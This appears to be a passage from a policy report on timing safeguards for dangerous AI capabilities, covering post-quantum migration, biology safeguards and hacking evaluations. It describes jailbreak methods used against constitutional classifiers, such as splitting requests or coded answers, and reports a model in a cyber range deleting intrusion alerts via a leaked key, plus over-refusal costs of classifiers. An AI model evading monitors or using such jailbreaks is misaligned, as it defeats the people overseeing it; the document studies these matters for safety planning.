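Since 2019, Mosca and Marco Piani, his colleague at the security company evolutionQ, have surveyed experts every year on how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to break a common form of RSA within a day. Each expert chooses a range of probabilities, so the average estimate is also a range, from the average of the low ends to the average of the high ends. In 2024, the average estimate for such a machine within ten years was 14% to 34%. In their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, it was 28%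 to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen.

The experts were responding to better hardware and better algorithms. In 2019 researchers thought breaking this form of RSA would take about 20 million qubits, but in May 2025 Craig Gidney showed that fewer than a million could be enough. The forecasts have moved in both directions. The surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances of a machine by the mid-2030s than the surveys that followed. Mosca and Piani think the experts became more cautious after the pandemic, when investors cut back and some research paused.

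The survey has weaknesses as a basis for a schedule. The security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, notes that only 26 experts answered, down from 37 two years earlier, and that none was based in China. One answer range ran from 30% to 70%, so two or three people changing their minds could shift the average noticeably. The survey also asks only about RSA, although elliptic curves protect much of today's traffic and would take about half as many qubits to break. Within weeks of the survey closing, new papers had cut the estimated size of the machine again. Ivezic would rather track such measurements directly than average opinions once a year.

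Mosca also has a commercial interest in the subject, since evolutionQ sells protection against quantum attacks. Project Eleven, which works on protecting cryptocurrencies, has one too. Its May 2026 forecast has a baseline of 2033, with 2030 and 2042 as the early and late cases (Project Eleven, 2026). But the survey's figures come from outside experts, and those figures would have to be very wrong to make the migration premature.

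In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), which requires agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It makes sense to move key establishment first, because only key establishment protects data that spies may already be copying. But if an agency sends a message under the old encryption in late 2030 and must keep it secret for ten years, the encryption has to hold until late 2040. That is about fifteen years after the survey, and the experts think a quantum computer able to break that encryption is more likely than not to exist by then. Even the accelerated schedule is probably too slow for such secrets.

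### Cost and progress by late 2026

In July 2024 the White House estimated that moving the federal government's priority systems to post-quantum encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. When it announced the earlier deadlines in *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), it told agencies to look for savings but gave no new total. Private companies have to pay for their own migrations.

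Nearly all the work of migrating comes before the new methods are in use. Engineers have to find every place where a system uses the old methods, then update software libraries, certificates and the specialised hardware that stores keys, some of which they will have to redesign. After that, the new methods add little overhead, mainly from larger keys and signatures. Since that overhead is so small compared with the harm from exposed secrets, even a modest chance that a quantum computer able to break the old methods will arrive early is a good reason to have the new ones ready.

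Starting too early also carries a risk, because the replacement may turn out to be weak. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a method that had reached the fourth round of NIST's process. Anyone who had already migrated to SIKE alone would have been worse off than before. One precaution is a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Moody and colleagues accept hybrids as a hedge but warn that they add complexity, which can create security flaws, and that most users will later need a second migration to remove the old method.

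By late 2026 progress was uneven. Web browsing was the easiest part to switch, because a few companies control most of the browsers and servers and can update them remotely. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it received already used post-quantum key establishment. Google had set a 2029 deadline for completing its switch.

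The federal government was still mostly planning its migration. Agencies had until October 22, 2026, to submit their plans. Five days later, NIST published a roadmap to help organisations write such plans, as Dille (2026) reported in *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*. NIST has until the end of 2027 to finish a trial migration of some of its own systems.

The 2030 deadline covers only an agency's most valuable and sensitive systems. According to the security firm Encryption Consulting, the president's budget office still gives 2035 as the date for migrating everything. *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, notes that the order sets no deadline for private operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, unless they are government contractors.

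### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. It told them to list every public-key method they use, upgrade the systems that issue certificates, and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. The agency said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment on sale today might be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

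The NSA and two other federal bodies gave a new reason for the hurry, disclosing that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly backed the call to migrate, according to Kelley (2026) in *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the methods have. The companies said that the weaknesses are absent from NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly reported the findings to the US government and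 consulted it on what to disclose and when.

Both companies are withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models, including those used only internally, to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They moved the migration of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems finishing sooner.

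The three agencies said jointly that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA warned in its own notice of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true, because a weakness that hardly anyone can exploit today is still serious for a government whose messages must stay secret for decades.

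Outsiders cannot judge the danger for themselves, since the companies have not named the affected methods or even said whether they include elliptic curves, which protect bitcoin payments and much web traffic. On December 6, Johnson (2026) read the companies' statement as strong evidence that no general collapse of encryption was imminent, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had already advised organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to hurry but recommended a "measured approach" for most others.

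Nobody knows how long the findings will be limited to a few groups. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. A foreign intelligence service that found the same weaknesses would have good reason to keep them secret so that it could go on reading other people's messages. The experts in Mosca and Piani's survey had a similar worry about quantum computers, and most of those who commented thought secret projects could bring the machine forward by two years or more. An organisation using Mosca's inequality should therefore base z on when someone might be able to break its encryption, which could be well before the public hears of it.

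### Why a replacement was ready

Most migration schedules assumed that quantum computers would threaten encryption in the 2030s, but AI models found weaknesses in existing encryption first, in 2026. The preparations still helped because cryptographers had replaced the mathematics that a quantum computer would attack, rather than adding a defence specific to quantum computers. The new mathematics happened not to have the weaknesses that the models found.

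If NIST had opened its competition in December 2026 and taken as long as it did the first time, the standards would have appeared in August 2034. AI might well have shortened that, but organisations would still have had nothing to switch to in the meantime. The Global Risk Institute's *A quantum of prevention for our cyber-security* says that engineers can remove malware or patch a faulty program soon after they discover it, but that replacing a broken cryptographic foundation takes years.

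Because the standards already existed, Anthropic and OpenAI could plan to finish in under seven months what they had expected to take several years. Their original schedule evidently depended in part on how much priority they gave the work, which they could change quickly. A power company with thousands of old devices in the field can speed up much less. Migration also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied, so the years agencies and companies went without adopting the available standards may still lead to harm.

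It was partly luck which methods turned out to be weak. In the same week as the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points whose geometry underlies two of NIST's three new standards. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic said that its technique does not break either standard in practice, but that the company was now "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. If the models had found a serious flaw in that mathematics, the organisations that migrated first, except those using hybrids, would have been the most exposed. NIST's third standard, for signatures, does not use lattices, and NIST has been evaluating further alternatives. Several security specialists now advise organisations to make their encryption easy to replace, whichever method they choose, so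 that the next migration takes less time.

Encryption was also unusually well suited to planning by forecast, because by 2026 researchers had already found a replacement and tested it in public for years. The remaining work was mostly funding and organising the migration, which an earlier deadline can speed up. Many AI safeguards have not reached that stage. For example, a developer that wants to be sure a highly capable model will not work against its instructions has no published standard to implement, and an earlier deadline would not create one. For such safeguards, the research is the part to start early, while nobody can yet estimate y.

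## Biological weapons safeguards switched on before the danger was confirmed, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with new safeguards against biological weapons. In July OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. Both companies acted because they could no longer show that their models were safe without the safeguards, though neither had shown that its model was dangerous enough to need them.

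Both companies were worried about uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it. With enough help from a model, someone with a science degree but no specialist training might manage work that used to require an expert. Unlike post-quantum encryption, these safeguards had no published standard, so the companies had to develop their own. That took longer than the few months between one model and the next.

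### Forecasts, preparation and release

Anthropic based its forecast on tests of its previous model. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model to be well below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the model had improved on some related tests, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to release its next most advanced model under the deployment and security standards for this threshold, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them through use.

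Some of the work began before that decision. In 2024 Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype of its main safeguard, a pair of classifiers that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) announced the results on February 3. Before releasing Opus 4 on May 22, Anthropic reduced the classifiers' false alarms and invited outsiders to attack them again, this time while they guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also set up monitoring that reviews conversations afterwards, hired firms to watch black markets for new attacks, and created exemptions for vetted users. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights.

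In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on June 18, 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold. It was already running early versions of its safeguards on models it rated below High, such as o3, and had used the experience to improve its automated systems and human review. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first product it classified as High in biology, 29 days after publishing the forecast, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025).

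| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | After the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Published June 18, 2025 |
| Preparation | Classifier research from 2024, other measures in spring 2025 | More than a year, with early versions already running on o3 |
| Safeguards required at release | May 22, 2025 | July 17, 2025 |

OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published with the release, that the safeguards built on more than a year of work. If the company had started when it published its forecast, it would have had four weeks to build them.

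### What the companies' tests found

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. Others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards, either Opus 4 or the less capable Sonnet 4. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been about 1.5.

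Anthropic concluded that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

That was sensible, because the measurement was very imprecise. Anthropic gave both averages a margin of 13 percentage points either way. Combining the extremes of those margins gives ratios from 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both of Anthropic's limits. The upper limit, five times the internet group's average, was also unreachable because it would have required a score of 125%. Every participant also made critical errors, so a higher score did not mean anyone had a workable plan.

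Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned Opus 4 over three days, found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. On two long virology exercises, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as reassuring and scores above 80% as a sign that a model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's limit of 27 and one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten experts on another virology test, so that test could no longer help distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

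OpenAI relied more on expert opinion and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent trained not to refuse. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, and thought it might do days of research in minutes. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a partly trained person back by months.

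The agent was not much better than earlier models on most of the benchmarks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But it also failed on 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong. It scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models at finding errors in laboratory procedures, though below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates.

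OpenAI also quizzed people without a background in biology. On one quiz, they averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without any AI model. On the other, they averaged 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. But they used the agent with its safeguards on, so the small difference is evidence that the safeguards worked and little evidence of what the model could do without them. The study was also designed to detect only a large effect.

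OpenAI found no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the agent as High because its earlier models had been close to that threshold. It argued that several improvements, each of which might look minor, could together take a model over the threshold.

More testing of this kind would not have settled the question for either company. Nobody can ethically ask novices to make a real weapon, so the companies had to measure substitutes, such as written plans and exam answers. These don't measure the practical skill people gain only in a laboratory. Anthropic said it was unsure how much that skill matters, and experts disagreed. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would go about making a weapon.

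### What "cannot rule out" changes

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on the burden of proof. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards unless the company could prove that Opus 4 was well below the threshold, which it could not do. If the policy had instead required proof that the model was dangerous, the same test results would have left it under ordinary safeguards.

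Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a capability threshold, from rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed that threshold. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually involve trials with people. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic said it expected "a substantial period" in which it could neither show that models were close to the threshold nor rule out the risk.

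The start-date formula supports acting during that period, because c/h is low when a safeguard costs little and the harm would be very large. Waiting for a positive finding means waiting until the capability has almost certainly arrived, which makes sense only if the safeguard costs nearly as much as the harm.

Reversing the burden of proof has drawbacks, though. The "cannot rule out" standard doesn't specify how small a risk a developer may ignore. It can also keep safeguards in place indefinitely, because danger becomes harder to rule out as models improve. OpenAI took the same precaution with its next major model, according to its *GPT-5* system card. A year later, it was still treating new models as High in biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*, and that same month it used similar wording about Astra's hacking ability. A developer that wants to avoid the expense of safeguards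 also has a reason to choose tests that make its models look harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI reduced this problem by bringing in outside testers, although each company still made the final decision itself.

### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic's main safeguard for Opus 4 was a set of constitutional classifiers, separate AI models that read a conversation and block dangerous parts of it. They were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model answers when it was trained to refuse. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field.

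*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build classifiers that detect harmful requests and answers. Developers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. It might permit explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example requests and answers for each category, and software translates, rephrases and disguises them using known jailbreaks. The developers train two classifiers on these examples and on a large number of harmless conversations. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it, repeatedly estimating how likely the whole answer is to be harmful and stopping it if the estimate gets too high. When a new threat appears, the developers can change the list and generate new examples.

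The classifiers can be useful without stopping every attack. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice usually cannot tell whether an answer is right. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer about each step, independently of the others, the chance of getting full answers about all of ten steps is about 0.6%.

To test the prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one. None of the jailbreaks they reported got the model to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

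### What the classifiers cost

The prototype was far too strict for customers, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted subjects, used more varied training examples and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The improved version blocked more than 95% of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% for a model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

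Those figures come from a version that covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The classifiers also blocked harmless questions about chemistry more often than other harmless questions, so an average over all users understates how often people who ask about chemistry are wrongly refused.

Attackers later found that they could split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in a code that made no sense without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the request. This was more robust but used 50% more computing power than the previous system. They then had a smaller classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious conversations,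 about 10% of the total, to the larger one.

In the final version, a probe replaced the small classifier. A probe is a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

| System | Computing power (previous system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
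|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The improvement in robustness is less certain than the saving. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system and two in the exchange classifier, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

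Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimated that the final version would add about 1% to the computing power needed for Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the first published system. It also reported that the refusal rate had fallen by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison is somewhat generous, because the previous system in the paper's table already had a refusal rate of just 0.073%, which the final version reduced by about a third.

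Building early made the safeguard practical. Most of the fall in refusals came before Anthropic released Opus 4, and much of the fall in the computing power it needed came afterwards. If Anthropic had started only when it saw the test results for Opus 4, it might have had little more than the prototype. It would then have had to refuse nearly half of its customers' requests, delay the release, or release the model without the safeguard. Waiting for the technique to mature would not have worked as well, because developers learned a lot from attacks on working versions and from real traffic.

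A cheaper safeguard should also be ready sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power is the only running cost and that the 23.7% overhead cost a fifth as much as the harm the safeguard prevented. Reducing the overhead to 1% lowers c/h from 0.2 to less than 0.01, so the safeguard should be working before the chance that the capability has arrived reaches 1%.

OpenAI built a similar two-stage system for ChatGPT agent. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks whether each answer is safe to show. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and roughly a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous content. It also trained the agent to withhold detailed help on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as genetic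 engineering. This could considerably hinder biologists, and OpenAI was preparing a less restricted version for vetted institutions.

### Later trials with novices

The largest public laboratory trial began a month after Anthropic released Opus 4. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus.

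Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The models helped people get further, and the group using them was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial could not detect a moderate effect on completing the whole process. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

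Tests on a computer gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no more than 30 minutes for each question.

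The two results are compatible because models in mid-2025 could supply a great deal of knowledge, but novices still struggled to turn it into laboratory work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for instance, models often gave people the wrong materials for one of the tasks.

Such trials are also slow, so a developer that waits for laboratory evidence will usually be learning about models it has already replaced. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nine months after the release of Opus 4. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory published *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* in December 2025, and the models OpenAI gave them for the study included o1, from 2024.

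### Whether the safeguards were too early or too narrow

The laboratory results are the best argument that the companies acted too early. They suggest that models in the summer of 2025 gave novices only modest practical help, and Opus 4 had scored within Anthropic's own acceptable range. Anthropic had already argued in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that acting early let it develop and test the safeguards before it needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed Opus 4 to be below the threshold. OpenAI said it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how much protection was enough. Running costs were so low that being some months early was a small loss, though the argument against acting early would have been much stronger for the prototype.

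Others could object that the safeguards were too narrow. Anthropic's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but at first its classifiers covered only biological ones. Anthropic also did not design them to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It answered that the main danger was sustained help with a long process. It prioritized biology because the worst outcomes, such as pandemics, are biological, and it was considering whether to extend the classifiers to other weapons. The narrow scope also meant that the classifiers blocked fewer legitimate requests.

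A further worry is how much now depends on the safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside critique, points out that ChatGPT agent was the first model for which OpenAI's safety case relied on safeguards, not just on the model's lack of dangerous abilities.

Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted an OpenAI executive as saying that the safeguards would need "near perfection". Before the release, Britain's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks in early versions of the agent, and OpenAI fixed them all. FAR.AI, a research group that also tested the agent, warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could be a single point of failure. OpenAI accepted that someone might find another universal jailbreak after release, and planned to respond by banning users and fixing the flaw quickly.

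The safeguards were also voluntary, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted at the time, and they protected only the models of the companies that adopted them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from models despite their safeguards. Only 11% of them used Opus 4, so this is mostly evidence about other models.

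OpenAI expected that some developers would not take the same precautions and that biological capabilities might soon be widely accessible, so it called for measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting new diseases earlier. It planned a biodefence meeting for July 2025. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme, begun in 2026, in which OpenAI sponsors access to its biology model for trusted developers of such defences.

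## Hacking tests used as forecasts, 2025 to early 2026

Hacking happens entirely on computers, so evaluators can test models for it more directly than they can for making a biological weapon. They can have a model attack a copy of a real system without harming anyone, and repeat the test on every new model. By late 2025 they had enough scores to draw trend lines and estimate when models would become dangerous. OpenAI responded to one such trend in December 2025 by planning as though each new model might reach the company's High threshold for cybersecurity. Eight weeks later it released the first model it treated as having reached that threshold.

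### Puzzles, exploits and simulated networks

The most common test is the capture-the-flag puzzle. Evaluators hide a short piece of text called the flag on a deliberately weak computer system, and the model has to find the weakness and use it to reach the flag. People also solve these puzzles for sport, which makes it easy to compare models with humans. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision completed significantly more challenges than 958 human-only teams did. Teams chose whether to use AI, so part of the gap may come from other differences between the two groups.

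Hacking puzzles test separate skills along attack paths written in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) notes that they leave out much of what makes a large attack succeed, such as deceiving staff, hiding from defenders and adapting when defenders respond. OpenAI's scoring is also generous, because it estimates how often at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. That is a sensible way to test whether a model has an ability at all, but a real attacker who failed eleven times first would probably be detected.

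Some benchmarks test whether a model can write exploits, which are programs or series of commands that take advantage of a flaw. These benchmarks use real flaws, and one public example, CVE-Bench, has 40 from open-source web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of them without describing the flaw or showing the model the application's code, so the model had to probe from outside. OpenAI scored the average success of single attempts, which measures consistency. But CVE-Bench doesn't cover flaws in operating systems, which matter more to a serious attacker than flaws in web applications.

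The most realistic of these tests is the cyber range, a simulated company network. The model gets a broad goal and must work out a plan, break into one machine, and use what it finds there to reach the next. OpenAI had 15 such scenarios by February 2026, and a model passed one if it succeeded at least once in 16 tries. Most had no defenders watching, and all were tidier than networks that people have used for years.

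One scenario included software that detects intruders. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, set off so many alerts that the software blocked it. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and captured the flag. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake, and the model failed the scenario after OpenAI removed it. OpenAI counted the scenario as a failure, but real networks also contain keys left in logs by mistake.

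OpenAI studied past attacks that had caused severe damage to connect the tests to real harm. Every attack had required finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI matched one test to each skill and treats success on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, if the testers drew out the model's full ability.

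### Comparing people with and without a model

None of these tests measures how much a model helps a person. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a study that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from the research organisation RAND to measure this. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical skills, attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked hacking tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

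With a model, the share of participants who finished the easiest chain rose by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with a model, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains. The models helped novices most with the first questions, perhaps because early success encouraged them to continue.

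The models' safeguards hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of the people refused had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models as customers got them, which would be lower than the uplift from a stolen or unprotected model.

RAND then gave the same challenges to newer models working alone. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with two models available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process froze. People in the trial had worked with a chatbot on the harder challenges for up to eight hours and almost always failed.

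By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, its main finding no longer described what a novice could do. The trial had measured how well people use a model's advice, but within months models could do the hacking without a person's help. As with the biology trials, the results came too late to guide releases, and hacking requires no laboratory work that would slow the change.

### Time horizons and doubling times

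Test scores are hard to use for forecasting dates because most stop at 100%. OpenAI's score on hacking puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early January 2026, but that date is weak evidence of what such a model could do to a real company.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It has no upper limit. Evaluators measure or estimate how long human experts take on a range of tasks. They then run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Some use 80% instead, which gives a shorter horizon. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed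 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

If the best models' horizons grow exponentially, a single number, the doubling time, describes the trend. A forecaster can then estimate when models will reach any chosen horizon:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(chosen horizon ÷ present horizon)

In November 2025 METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon on software tasks at 2 hours 42 minutes. Reaching 20 hours would take about 2.9 doublings (log₂ of 20/2.7), which is 20 months if the horizon doubles every 7 months and 10 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

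IFP, in work published in 2026, cites a doubling time of roughly 7 months for software engineering, which reflects the longer history. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, gives 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software. AISI's estimate for hacking also shortened, from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, counting from the arrival in late 2024 of models that reason at length before they answer.

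AISI's shorter estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. METR's data also support it, since AISI calculated from them that 80% horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because programming and hacking use many of the same skills and both organisations test many of the same models.

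### How much notice a warning threshold gives

A developer can use the same arithmetic to choose a warning threshold. Suppose models become dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours and the developer sets its warning at 10 hours. Going from 10 to 40 hours takes two doublings, so the developer gets two doubling times of notice.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Notice from a warning set at a quarter |
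|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 16 months |
| Figure cited by IFP, 2026 | Software | 7 months | 14 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| AISI's calculation from METR's data | Software | 4.2 months | 8.4 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Largely software | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

A safeguard with a 12-month lead time would be ready in time with 14 months' notice but almost five months late with 7.2 months' notice. To get 14 months' notice at the faster rate, the developer would have to set its warning threshold at about a fifteenth of the dangerous horizon, or 2.7 hours in this example. Developers therefore need to revise a warning threshold whenever the doubling time changes, even if the dangerous horizon stays the same.

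Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, measured the distance to danger in effective compute instead of task length. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold rise and to set its warnings with a sixfold buffer. If effective compute doubles every four months, a sixfold buffer lasts about 10 months. But a model might score just below the warning in one test and not be tested again until effective compute had risen fourfold, eight months later, leaving only about 2.3 months. Anthropic also planned to test at fixed dates, which would recover some of the lost time.

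Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve the same purpose. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the Critical Capability Level itself. The warning time an alert gives depends on how far its threshold is below the dangerous level and how fast models are improving. Suppose, for illustration, that the alert threshold was a quarter of the dangerous horizon and the model reached it in June 2025. A planner using AISI's estimate of an 8-month doubling time would have expected models to reach the dangerous level in October 2026. With the 4.7-month estimate, which AISI did not have until February 2026, the planner would have expected it in March 2026.

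The time horizons are less certain than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times are wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a 3.6-month doubling time, an estimated 7.2 months' notice could then be as little as 2.9 months or as much as 11.5.

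The same proportional increase in task length may also be harder for models at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the arithmetic is more reliable for a warning at 10 hours than for one at 10 minutes.

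### OpenAI's decision to prepare for High

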